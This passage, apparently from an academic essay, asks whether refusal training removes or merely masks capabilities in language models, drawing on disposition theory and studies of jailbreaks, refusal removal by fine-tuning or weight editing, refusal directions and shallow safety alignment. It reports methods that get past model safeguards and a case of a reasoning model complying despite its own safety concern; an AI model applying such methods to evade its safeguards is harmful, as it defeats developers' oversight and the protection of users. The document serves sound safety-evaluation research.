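Clarke's main example is a strong man who acquires an intrinsic property that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. The man would never lift a heavy object, but he has the same muscles as people who are clearly strong, and Clarke thinks he is strong too. Clarke also argues that an intrinsic fink plays the same causal role as an extrinsic one, so anyone who accepts that Martin's machine is a fink should accept that a fink can be inside the object. His example of an intrinsic mask comes from a childhood game of American football, in which he broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He thinks he had the power to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball masked it.

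Choi replied that this reasoning leads to absurd conclusions, an argument Kittle (2015) sets out in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. If having the right muscles makes the man strong, then having the right microstructure should make aluminium disposed to corrode right through, since it has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals do so. Aluminium doesn't corrode through, because exposure to oxygen gives it a dense protective skin. By Clarke's reasoning, the skin masks a disposition to corrode, and a healthy bird's wings mask a disposition to drop out of the sky. Clarke answered that he can treat the man and the metal differently, and Choi said that Clarke needs a principled way to tell them apart.

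Fara proposed that an object can have an intrinsic mask if the mask is temporary. Suppose acidic food gives you a stomach ache, but you have just drunk some milk that will protect you for a while. Fara thinks you are still disposed to get a stomach ache from lemons. If surgeons permanently altered your gut to protect you, you would lose the disposition. His rule also explains why an ordinary brick isn't disposed to roll. One could describe the brick as a sphere with corners in the way, but the corners are permanent. Choi replied with the example of a brick that regularly changes between a rectangular shape and a spherical one. Its corners are temporary, but nobody would say that it is disposed to roll while it is rectangular. Handfield and Bird also doubt that milk lining someone's stomach is intrinsic to that person, any more than a person is intrinsic to the office they are sitting in.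 If Fara is right, though, they need only narrow their claim to masks that are relatively permanent.

Ashwell objects to the copy test itself. Imagine a fruit that is acidic enough to taste sour but also contains a protein that makes acid taste sweet. On Choi's view, the fruit is not disposed to taste sour. Now suppose someone has a spray ready that would stop the protein from affecting the tongue. The fruit would then taste sour, so it seems Choi should now say it is disposed to taste sour. But an exact copy with no spray nearby would not be. Whether a fruit is disposed to taste sour would then depend on its surroundings. This undermines the assumption that exact copies have the same dispositions, and with it the main argument against intrinsic masks. Everett also defended intrinsic finks, masks and mimics, using an example of a fink that he thought better than Clarke's. He concluded that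 they defeat Choi's way of separating dispositions from properties like shape.

Kittle thinks that the absurdity in Choi's cases comes from vague descriptions. "Disposed to fall when unsupported" could describe several dispositions unless we specify the circumstances. A healthy bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum, and at an altitude of 10 to 20 kilometres, and neither claim sounds absurd. It would be absurd only to say that the bird is disposed to fall in the same circumstances in which it flies. Even then, much depends on how often an object must do something to count as disposed to do it. If the bird has to fly in 90 percent of cases to be disposed to fly, it can also be disposed to fall only if falling in 10 percent of cases or fewer is enough. In football, a boy might count as disposed to score if he scores on 30 percent of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it on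 20 percent. He can have both dispositions, so one can mask the other.

Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, looks for a test that separates the strong man from the aluminium. His example is Batfink, a robot that carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it. A built-in modulator disconnects the battery at the moment of contact, so touching it is safe. Ashwell had asked why something would need a safety device if it weren't dangerous, and opponents can answer that the robot would become dangerous without the device. Tugby argues that if someone detached the modulator and changed nothing else, the robot would gain only the absence of a modulator, and an absence can't make a robot able to electrocute people. He concludes that the battery must have given it that disposition all along.

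Tugby generalises this into two conditions that are together enough to make a disposition intrinsically finkable. The object must have a part that we would ordinarily think confers the disposition, and someone must be able to remove the fink without making any other positive change to the object. Aluminium fails the second condition, because the only way to stop it forming its skin is to turn it into something else, such as an alloy. The brick fails the first, because a solid brick doesn't have a spherical part in any ordinary sense. The bird meets both, and Tugby accepts this result because a bird has to work constantly to stay in the air. He is also willing to say that Jim is disposed to be poisoned by milk.

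The weak point is the claim about absences. Handfield can say that removing the modulator changes the robot's overall state, on which its dispositions depend. Tugby replies that everything positive in the new state was there before the removal. The remaining disagreement is whether the fact that an object has certain parts and no others can help to ground what it would do.

### What the two sides imply about a refusing model

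If Choi, Handfield and Bird are right, the Brindle model is like the enchanted glass. It would decline if asked about the kettle, and so would every exact copy, so it lacks the capability to answer. Fine-tuning that brings the answers back produces a different model, with different weights, that has the capability. On this view, the removal hypothesis is true by definition whenever the refusal comes from the weights.

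That supports the removal hypothesis only weakly, because Handfield says explicitly that he is making a conceptual claim about when we apply words like "fragile", not describing a fink physically overpowering a disposition. Choi's glass keeps its fragile microstructure until something strikes it. Neither that glass nor a steel bar counts as fragile on this view, but lifting the enchantment would make the glass fragile, while the steel would need a new structure. To tell which of the two the Brindle model resembles, someone who accepts the view would still need to find out whether the weights that stored the manual survived refusal training.

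Ashwell's fruit raises a problem here too. A tester can alter a model's activations from outside without changing its weights, and this can stop the model from refusing. With the tester's tool attached, the model would state the tank size. If that is enough for the model to have the capability, then two models with identical weights can differ in capability because of a tool outside both of them, and the copy test fails. Someone who denies intrinsic masks could say that the capability belongs to the model and the tool together. But the same tool doesn't get the ignorant model to state the tank size, and the obvious explanation is a difference in the weights.

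If intrinsic masks are possible, a model that refuses can still have the capability and mask it. Whether it does depends on which defence of intrinsic masks one accepts. Fara's rule counts a temporary change as a mask and a lasting one as a loss. Trained refusal lasts until somebody trains the model again, so under this rule the model seems to have lost the capability. An instruction at the start of one conversation not to discuss kettles would be temporary, but it is outside the weights in any case.

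On Kittle's account, the answer depends on how often the model answers and how often it must answer to count as disposed to. Suppose the Brindle model, asked bluntly for the tank size, refuses in 97 runs out of 100 and answers correctly in three. It can be disposed both to refuse and to answer, as long as three percent is enough to count as a disposition to answer. Three percent might be enough for a dangerous procedure, since a user can ask a hundred times. If the model refuses every time, it isn't disposed to answer a blunt request at any threshold, and we have to look at other circumstances.

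The result of Tugby's test depends on how the developer trained the model to refuse. If the developer trained a small set of extra weights to produce refusals and left the original weights as they were, someone could detach the extra weights, and the model would closely match the Batfink case. Ordinary refusal training instead replaces old values throughout the network with new ones. To undo it, someone has to replace the values again, which looks like a positive change. A defender of masking would have to show that this change only cancels the refusal, and fine-tuning on examples about the kettle may do much more than that.

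Handfield and Bird consider the objection that a capability is weaker than a disposition, so arguments about fragility don't carry over. For example, a person can be capable of smoking without being disposed to smoke. They reply that lasting internal obstacles can remove capacities too, since nobody has the capacity to work out a sum so long that they would die before finishing it. The reply is convincing for death, but a model's refusal to state a tank size seems closer to not smoking, because a non-smoker could smoke if she chose to, while nobody could finish the sum by choosing to.

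### Ascribing the capability to part of the network

A defender of masking can try to avoid the dispute by assigning the capability to one part of the network and the refusal to another. Handfield and Bird describe a physical case that works this way. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but a fail-safe mechanism drops boron rods into the pile when radiation rises. The uranium keeps its disposition throughout, while the combination of uranium, rods and mechanism has no disposition to melt down, assuming the mechanism works. Whether an interferer is intrinsic therefore depends on which object we are talking about.

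If refusal is in a different part of the network from the manual, it is extrinsic to the part that holds the manual. Even someone who rejects intrinsic masks can then say that this part has a masked disposition, and that it has the capability although the model as a whole lacks it. This also fits how people use open weights, because anyone who downloads them can take the network apart, whereas users of a hosted service can interact only with the whole system.

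Attributing the capability to one part of a model and treating the rest as a mask raises problems, which Handfield and Bird illustrate with a pocket calculator. The calculator's processor needs memory to add long numbers, because it has to carry digits from one column to the next. Without memory, it can add only two digits and perhaps a carried one. So we can't say that the processor can add any two numbers and that the ten-digit display and limited memory only get in the way. In the same way, the part of a network that encodes the tank size may not be able to recognise a question or write a sentence. The whole model answers the question, so someone has to explain how a capability of the whole follows from what the part does.

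Another difficulty is what Handfield and Bird call the privileging problem. The processor together with the memory is just as much a part as the processor alone, and has a different disposition, so we need a reason to pick out the processor. Tugby's brick raises a similar worry, since anyone free to carve it up at will can find a sphere, a star or a butterfly in it. A network with billions of weights can be divided in far more ways. A tester who may keep any subset of the weights and discard the rest could perhaps find one that gives the right tank size, even in the ignorant model, but she would have learned about her search rather than about the model's capability.

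So the tester needs a reason for choosing a part, and that reason can't come from the answer she wants. Handfield and Bird suggest that, for brains, evolution might supply one by fixing what a region is for. Training history could supply one for a model. If the developer kept a copy from before refusal training, a tester could identify the components that produced the tank size in that copy and then check whether they still work in the refusing model. This would answer the privileging problem fairly well. But it requires the old copy and a network with separate components for knowing and refusing, and refusal training may not have left them so neatly separated.

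### Ascribing a narrower disposition

The other solution keeps the whole model and changes the description of its disposition. Kittle illustrates this with an example from Fisher. A factory worker wraps some breakable objects in foam, and a vandal who is short of time hits them without unwrapping them. Only the vases survive. The worker is right that the vases are disposed to break when struck without foam, and the vandal is right that they are not disposed to break when struck in it. Choi and Gundersen treat the packed glass the same way, and on their account the Brindle model may be disposed to state the tank size when it is asked and refusal is absent.

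Both sides can accept this description. It can also be tested, as long as the tester defines "refusal is absent" without mentioning the right answer, for example as the model attempting the question instead of declining. A model that attempts the question and gets the tank size wrong then counts against the claim.

The difficulty is that foam is outside a vase, while the refusal is inside the model. We can strike the same vase with and without its wrapping, but to strike the enchanted glass without its enchantment, we would need a glass with different intrinsic properties. "Disposed to break when struck and not enchanted" may be true only in the sense that the glass would become breakable if someone changed it. Shoemaker calls this a conditional power. In his example, a piece of butter shaped like a knife has the power to cut wood conditionally on turning into steel, but few people would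 call the butter a cutting tool. The ignorant model likewise has the power to describe the kettle, conditionally on being trained on the manual.

Unlike the enchantment, refusal in a language model isn't triggered by every prompt, which helps the tester. If the Brindle model declines a blunt question but attempts the same question in the middle of a story about a kitchen, she has found a circumstance without refusal and hasn't changed the weights. As long as the story didn't contain the tank size, she can ascribe the narrower disposition to the same model that refuses, whatever view one takes of intrinsic masks.

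If a model refuses every phrasing a tester tries, prompting alone can't show her whether it still has the capability. She can switch off the refusal by changing the model's activations or weights, but she is then describing what the model would do after that change. The smaller the change, the more she learns about the original model. Switching off refusal without adding any information about kettles is a small change. Fine-tuning on four hundred questions from the manual comes much closer to giving the model a new capability, even if the model gives the right tank size in both cases.

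## Capability as success when the model tries

A tester needs to tell attempts from refusals to credit the Brindle model with a capability that it shows only when it doesn't refuse. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* bases its account on that difference. Roughly, they hold that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. On their view, a refusal isn't a failure, because it isn't an attempt.

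### The conditional analysis of model abilities

Philosophers have analysed human abilities along these lines for more than a century: a person is able to swim if and only if she would swim if she tried. This resembles the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, with trying as the stimulus. Harding and Sharadin adapt it to models, and their definition comes to this:

> A model can do a task if and only if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions where the best explanation of its output is that it was trying to do the task.

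The model here is only the trained network, identified by its weights and architecture. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the procedure that picks each next word, any instructions the developer inserts and any filter on the output.

Harding and Sharadin explain the definition with Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he has the skill, he keeps it in poor light, so failing there doesn't show that he lacks it. The definition requires reliable success because he could get one vase right by luck. He could also get every vase right without the skill, perhaps because he has memorised these vases or because the forgeries happen to be the ones in the worst condition. The clause about explanation excludes these cases, since Kevin would be doing something other than detecting forgeries.

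Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for the clause about explanation. Although trying sounds like something only a mind can do, they say their account doesn't depend on whether what the clause describes "really" counts as trying.

### How to tell an attempt from something else

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test in which an output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when someone changes a detail the task depends on, and stays the same when someone changes an irrelevant detail. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?". Suppose instead that the prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question. The model gives the right answer, but it would also give 57 for 24 + 34, so it is following an instruction and not adding.

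The test distinguishes the models in the Brindle example. A stock refusal isn't an attempt, because it is the same whether the question is about the tank or the boiling time. The ignorant model is trying and failing if it says that the tank holds 1.7 litres and the water boils in four minutes, and repeats both figures when the tester rewords the questions.

A refusal can also change with the question, as when "I can't discuss the Brindle's tank size" becomes "I can't discuss the Brindle's boiling time". A tester who compared only the wording would wrongly count this as an attempt, so she has to check whether the reply contains an answer. A developer might also train a model to give false tank sizes instead of declining. Those replies would change with the question just as honest mistakes would, and the tester would record failed attempts by a model that may know the manual perfectly. A multiple-choice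 test could expose this. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing gets about 25 percent right by guessing, and a model that scores far below that over many questions must have some way of telling which option to avoid.

Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't settle every case. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the tester has no irrelevant change to make. Two capabilities could also produce the same outputs in all conditions. They suggest the tester may then have to look inside the model and intervene on what it computes.

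### Filters, jailbreaks and refusal training

Harding and Sharadin classify a perfect output filter as a mask. The model behind it keeps the capability, because the filter is a background condition and the definition requires the model to succeed under only one set of such conditions. The model loses a "deployment-specific" ability, meaning the ability to succeed under the conditions in which people actually use it.

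A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Harding and Sharadin treat it as a change in background conditions too, so if the Brindle model reliably answers questions about the kettle under one style of prompt, that is enough to show that it has the capability. A hundred jailbreaks that all end in refusal are much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because some untried prompt might still work and nobody can try them all.

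A jailbreak that contains the answer can make copying look like capability, and the behavioural test may not catch it. If a user pastes the manual into a long role-play, the model's answers will vary with the question and stay consistent when the question is reworded. The tester can check for copying by editing the pasted text. If she changes 1.5 litres to 1.2 and the model's answer changes to match, the model is copying.

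Published success rates for jailbreaks sometimes measure how often a model tries to comply, rather than how often it succeeds when it tries. Harding and Sharadin quote a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues that counted an attack as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the harmful request. By that standard, an attack could succeed on 90 percent of prompts even if the model gave wrong instructions every time.

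Harding and Sharadin apply the same distinction to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They think that, for most capabilities, this training makes a model try to do harmful things less often but doesn't change how often it succeeds when it tries. They think this because the training makes only a few, limited updates to the weights, and because new prompts or further fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back. They treat success after fine-tuning as only indirect evidence about the original model.

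### Twelve attempts out of two hundred

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a protocol. The tester decides what counts as the task and as success, writes many questions, and asks the model each one under several sets of background conditions. She also decides in advance how to test whether an output is an attempt, and discards every output that fails the test. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, and otherwise lacks it.

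Suppose she puts 200 questions about the Brindle to the refusing model. It declines 188 of them and attempts 12, of which it gets 9 right. The two ways of scoring are:

$$\text{raw success} = \frac{9}{200} = 4.5\% \qquad \text{success on attempts} = \frac{9}{12} = 75\%$$

The model looks ignorant by its raw score and competent by its score on attempts, but 12 attempts are very few. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions in small samples, gives a 95 percent interval of about 47 to 91 percent. If she found 48 attempts and the model got 36 right, the score would still be 75 percent, but the interval would narrow to about 61 to 85 percent. Harding and Sharadin warn against making claims about a model's capabilities when it attempts only a narrow range of questions.

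The interval accounts only for the chance error of a small sample. It assumes that the 12 questions are a random draw from the 200, but the model attempts only the questions that don't trigger a refusal, and those may be unusual in other ways. A question such as "Should I empty the kettle before I put it away?" hardly looks like a question about the Brindle, so it may not trigger a refusal, and a model can also answer it from general knowledge of kettles. A question about the descaling procedure is more likely to trigger a refusal and harder to guess.

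The effect can be large. Suppose that 40 of the 200 questions are easy and the model would get 90 percent of them right, while the other 160 are hard and it would get 20 percent right. If it attempted everything, it would get 36 easy questions and 32 hard ones right, for a total of 68, or 34 percent. If it attempts only ten easy questions and two hard ones, it should get about nine right. The tester would then measure 75 percent accuracy, more than twice the model's accuracy on the full set. The bias could also run the other way, if the questions the model attempts happen to be the obscure ones.

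Unless we assume something about the 188 refused questions, the model's score without refusals could be anything from 4.5 to 98.5 percent. It might have got all of them wrong, for a total of 9 correct answers, or all of them right, for a total of 197.

The tester can improve on this by varying the prompts until the model attempts more of the questions, including ones it refused before, though repeating the same easy question wouldn't help. She can also give the ignorant model the same 12 questions. If it gets eight right, nine correct answers from the refusing model are no evidence that its knowledge of the manual survived safety training.

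### FAR AI's safety gap

Researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured attempts and success separately in models whose weights anyone can download. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied five sizes of Meta's Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They were interested in what they call effective dangerous capability, a model's capacity to give accurate and usable help with a harmful request. They estimated it as a product:

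$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge but are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model goes along with, as judged by another language model. The safety gap is the product of accuracy and compliance after the researchers removed the model's refusals, minus the same product before. They removed refusals by brief fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly, without training.

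The Llama models' accuracy on biology rose with size, from about 55 percent in the smallest to about 85 percent in the largest. Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with harmful requests from typically under 5 percent to up to 95 percent. One original model, with 70 billion weights, complied much more often than the other originals.

An example with round figures shows why the gap grows with scale. Suppose every model complies with 4 percent of requests before the change and 95 percent after it. The smallest model's product rises from 0.02 to 0.52, and the largest model's from 0.03 to 0.81. The gap is about 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one, although the originals look almost equally safe. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both families. The products for most of the original models stayed below 0.05 at every size, because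 larger models knew more but also refused more reliably. A developer who tested only the original models would have seen scores near zero at every size while the models' knowledge grew, which is why Dombrowski and colleagues call such tests misleading for open-weight models.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude from their accuracy results that the safeguards mainly suppress compliance and leave knowledge alone. They scored each question by which of the letters A to D the model assigned the highest probability as the start of its reply, which gives an answer even if the model would probably have refused. The original models, with their refusal training intact, did about as well as the altered ones, so the fine-tuning can't have supplied the knowledge that these questions test.

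That goes a little further than the comparison allows, because they compared the released models with versions altered afterwards, not with the same models before refusal training. If refusal training had lowered a model's accuracy from 90 to 85 percent, and removing the refusals had not restored it, the two scores would still have matched. Picking the right option is also easier than writing out a correct procedure unaided, so the remaining knowledge could be good enough for the multiple-choice test but too patchy for anything else.

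The product combines accuracy on harmless questions with compliance on harmful ones, so it is a fair estimate only if the model is equally good at answering both kinds. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions. It also doesn't correct for guessing, since a model that answers every question at random would score 0.25.

Removing refusals can also make a model's answers worse. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The direct edit caused almost no loss.

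### Testing a version without refusal training

Anthropic's helpful-only versions let testers measure a capability without interference from refusals. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) also use "helpful-only" for released models whose refusals have been removed. Harding and Sharadin say that fine-tuning produces a new model, so on their account a developer with a helpful-only score still has to infer what the safety-trained model can do.

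If testers prompt the helpful-only version thoroughly and it still can't do a task, the released model very probably can't either, because refusal training has no obvious way of adding skill at a task that it teaches the model to decline. This assumes that the two versions share the rest of their training. If the developer gave the released model extra programming practice after making the helpful-only version, the older version's failure at a hacking task is much weaker evidence that the released model would fail too.

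If the helpful-only version succeeds, the developer should plan on the assumption that the released model has the capability too, although she can't tell from the score whether refusal training damaged it. Suppose a helpful-only version of the Brindle model attempts all 200 questions and gets 68 right, including 9 of the 12 that the refusing model attempted. The developer can see that those 12 were easier than the rest, and that the refusing model did no worse on them than the helpful-only version. She still has no direct evidence of what the refusing model knows about the other 188.

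When two products share the same weights, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do according to Anthropic's 2026 system card, testers don't have to infer one model's capabilities from another's. Testing Mythos 5.1 can reveal capabilities that classifiers outside the model hide from Fable 5.1's users. But the two products also share trained refusals, so anything that refusal training hides stays hidden in both. A helpful-only version removes those refusals too, but has different weights. A developer who reports only a Mythos 5.1 score could still underestimate what someone with the weights could get the model to do.

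Dombrowski and colleagues found in a 2025 review that developers of open-weight models had published less about such tests. Meta generally gave no figures for dangerous capabilities. Alibaba reported that Qwen 2.5 rarely complied with harmful requests, but as far as Dombrowski and colleagues knew, the company had not tried to get past the model's refusals.

### Why refusals give way

Harding and Sharadin's account implies that refusal training makes attempts rarer, but it doesn't explain why attempts come back so easily. Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that training on human preferences only reinforces shallow dispositions to respond to certain prompts in certain ways. A model that has learned to decline a request for a bomb will typically decline a similar request for a missile, but it may comply with a harmful prompt that doesn't resemble anything in its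 training.

Millière thinks many jailbreaks work by making the model's norms conflict. Developers train a model to be helpful and harmless, and a prompt can make a refusal look like a failure to help someone in urgent need. A person facing this conflict can stop and weigh the two obligations, although people under pressure often fail to do so. Millière argues that an ordinary language model has no such process, and that its reply depends on which disposition the prompt's wording activates more strongly. Developers can train the model to resist each new attack, but only after the attack has appeared.

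On this argument, refusal is a disposition, like the capability it hides. It has its own stimulus and manifestation, and a jailbreak is a circumstance in which it doesn't manifest. Kittle's account of the boy who is disposed both to score and to drop the ball fits this view well.

Millière also claims that preference training does not remove unwanted capacities and only makes them harder to reach with ordinary prompts. This is separate from his claim that refusals are patchy. Refusals could be patchy whether the knowledge behind them is damaged or intact, so the success of new jailbreaks at getting compliance doesn't show that the capacities survived. To argue that they did, he relies on earlier studies, including 2024 work which found that such training mainly changes the first few words of a model's reply. He also cites the return of harmful behaviour after a little fine-tuning, though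 the removal hypothesis predicts that too.

He extends the argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In his examples from DeepSeek's R1, released in 2025, the model sometimes raised a safety concern in its reasoning and then complied anyway. In another case it refused in its final answer, but its reasoning contained the kind of material it withheld. A tester who read only the final answer would record a refusal and discard the run, although the model had attempted the task in its reasoning. A tester who read the reasoning would still have to check whether the material was correct.

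### The model that never tries

Suppose refusal training were deep enough that the Brindle model declined every question about the kettle, whatever the prompt. The tester would discard all 200 outputs and have nothing to score. Harding and Sharadin raise a similar objection to their own definition, using a model that never tries to produce hate speech. They think we would want to say that training had removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and then their definition would imply that it has the ability. They are unsure whether that conditional is definitely true or false, because they use "trying" in such a thin sense.

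Chisholm and Lehrer raised this objection in the 1960s against the conditional analysis of human abilities. In Lehrer's example, someone offers a man a bowl of red candy, but he has a pathological aversion to it and can't bring himself to try to take a piece. If he did try, he would succeed, since nothing else is in his way. So the conditional is true, yet it seems wrong to say he is able to take one.

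Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt a repair by Mandelkern and colleagues (2017). On the repaired analysis, a person can do something if and only if there is an action practically available to her that, if she tried it, would typically result in her doing that thing. Because the action she tries can differ from the one she ends up doing, the analysis helps with a nervous dancer who can dance, but not by trying to dance. The man with the aversion lacks the ability because no action practically available to him would end with him holding the candy.

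Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is to a text-only model by the probability that the model writes something that counts as doing it. A perfect refuser gives almost no probability to any answer about the kettle, so by this measure it lacks the capability to answer.

This is awkward for their view that ordinary refusal training changes only how often the model tries. If a capability requires available actions, and availability is a matter of probability, then a model that attempts 12 questions out of 200 seems to have lost some of its capability already. Harding and Sharadin could reply that an action needs only a small probability to count as available, or that the model only has to be likely to attempt the task under its most favourable prompt. With either reply, a capability would disappear only when attempts became extremely rare under all prompts.

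The repair also faces a dilemma in the human case. It needs an account of "practically available" that explains what a person is able to try. If the account is wrong, there will be more counterexamples like the red candy. A man unaware of his aversion, for instance, might sincerely decide to take a piece and then find that he couldn't try. If the account is right, it is already an account of ability, at least for those who think that trying is just acting, and the conditional adds nothing. This is less of a worry for models, because a tester can measure the probability of an attempt separately from the rate of success on attempts, as Dombrowski and colleagues did with compliance and accuracy.

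To avoid the problem, Jaster (2020) holds in *Agents' Abilities* that an agent has an ability if and only if she succeeds in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to act. A brainwashed member of a cult can't form the intention to leave, so there are no such situations. The proportion is then either undefined, because it is zero divided by zero, or zero, and he lacks the ability to leave in either case. The tester's empty score sheet likewise shows no successes out of no attempts.

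Which situations are relevant depends on what we want to know. Jaster's example is Fred, who has a gymnast's skill but a broken arm. He can do a handstand in the general sense, where we count situations in which his arm is healthy, but not in the here-and-now sense, where we count only situations in which it is broken. A trained refusal could be like the broken arm or like the brainwashing. If someone uses the model through a website, the relevant situations all include the refusal, but if they have downloaded the weights, situations without it can count too. Whether the same model counts as able can therefore depend on which user we are discussing.

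As with the enchanted glass and the steel bar, each of these verdicts is the same for two models that always refuse, even if one still has the manual encoded in its weights and the other never read it. Harding and Sharadin suggest that when a model rarely tries, the tester might judge success by its internal states instead of its outputs. For the Brindle model, the tester would check whether the network still represents the tank size while declining to state it.

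## What refusal training changes inside the network

A tester may not be able to tell two refusing models apart by their transcripts. With access to the weights, the tester can also record each model's activations while it processes a prompt, and change them to see how the reply changes.

### Activations and directions

A model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per token after each one.

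The 4,096 numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Suppose a researcher records the activations for many prompts about kettles and many about other things, then averages each group. If there were only two numbers per token, the averages might be (5, 2) for kettles and (1, 2) for everything else. Subtracting the second from the first gives (4, 0), a direction in activation space. The further a new prompt's activations lie along this direction, the more they resemble those of the kettle prompts. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) defines a refusal direction in the same way, by comparing harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless ones.

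Researchers compare two directions a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are at right angles, in which case moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.016 in magnitude.

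A researcher can also train a probe, a simple classifier that uses activations to predict a property of the prompt, such as whether it is harmful. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the rest of the network may not use it. To find out, the researcher has to change the activations. If strengthening a signal makes the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it makes the model stop refusing harmful ones, the signal is a cause of refusal.

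### What a mask and a deletion would look like

If refusal training masks the Brindle manual, the network should contain two processes that come apart. One produces the tank size from the question, and the other produces a signal that diverts the reply into a refusal. Suppressing the signal should then bring back the correct tank size, although nobody has given the model any information about kettles. (Whether something in the model's own weights deserves the name "mask" is the dispute about intrinsic masks, and the experiments don't depend on it.)

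If refusal training erased the model's knowledge of the manual, suppressing the refusal signal would still stop the refusals, but the model would get the tank size wrong. It might write a fluent descaling procedure with the right number of steps but the wrong chemicals.

A tester therefore needs to know whether refusal is a separable signal and whether the answers it blocks are correct. Most research on network internals concerns the first question.

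### The first words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked where in a reply refusal training makes a difference. They used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer that another model had written. They fed the answers token by token to a base model and to its refusal-trained version, and at each position compared the probabilities that the two models gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

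$$D_t = \sum_v p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here x is the request, y_{<t} is the part of the answer before position t, and v runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly. Suppose the answer can open in only two ways, with a refusal or with compliance. If the trained model gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.15. If, later in the answer, the trained model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.02.

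Qi and colleagues tested two model families, Llama 2 and Gemma. In both, the safety-trained model's predictions differed from the base model's much more at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, when the two models predicted the continuation similarly. Qi and colleagues called this pattern shallow safety alignment. When the reply already began with the opening words of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50 percent.

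The base models rarely gave harmful replies when those replies began with a refusal. On its own, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For Gemma 7B it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. The base models had learned during pretraining how to continue a refusal, so refusal training can succeed by teaching only the opening.

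This fits the masking hypothesis, because a model that changes mainly at its first few tokens doesn't seem to have lost much. But the divergence is an average, and most words in an answer carry no special knowledge, so the average could hide the loss of crucial facts. Suppose refusal training had erased those facts, and the divergence between the two models was 2 wherever a crucial fact belonged and 0.02 elsewhere. If 3 percent of the answers have a crucial fact at a given position, the average there is only 0.08, which would look like agreement on a graph whose first few points are well above 1. The measurement also gives the model the harmful answer up to each point, so a damaged model can pick up hints from it.

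### Why training changes the start and leaves the rest

Qi and colleagues suggested that ordinary refusal training gives a model no reason to change more than the opening of its replies. People who write example refusals don't write answers that begin by complying and then stop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model scores only replies that the language model produces. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so training almost never penalises it for one.

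Two papers from 2026 look for the cause in the training algorithm. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that the gradient, the signal that tells the algorithm how to adjust each weight, is concentrated on early tokens. An early token influences every later prediction, so the weights that shape it receive gradient from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only its own term and its signal has to pass through a long context. The main evidence is that the divergence measured in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later on, but this is also the pattern the paper set out to explain. The paper also lists the tokens to which the base model still gave more probability than the trained one. These were mostly punctuation and formatting, so they are little evidence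 of whether dangerous knowledge survived.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a simpler reason: the later words of a refusal teach the model almost nothing, because the base model already expects them. For a token to which the model gives probability p, the loss pushes up that token's score with a strength of 1 − p. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first word after a harmful request, the push is 0.98. If it gives "request" a probability of 0.95 after "I cannot fulfil your", the push is 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than

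$$C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

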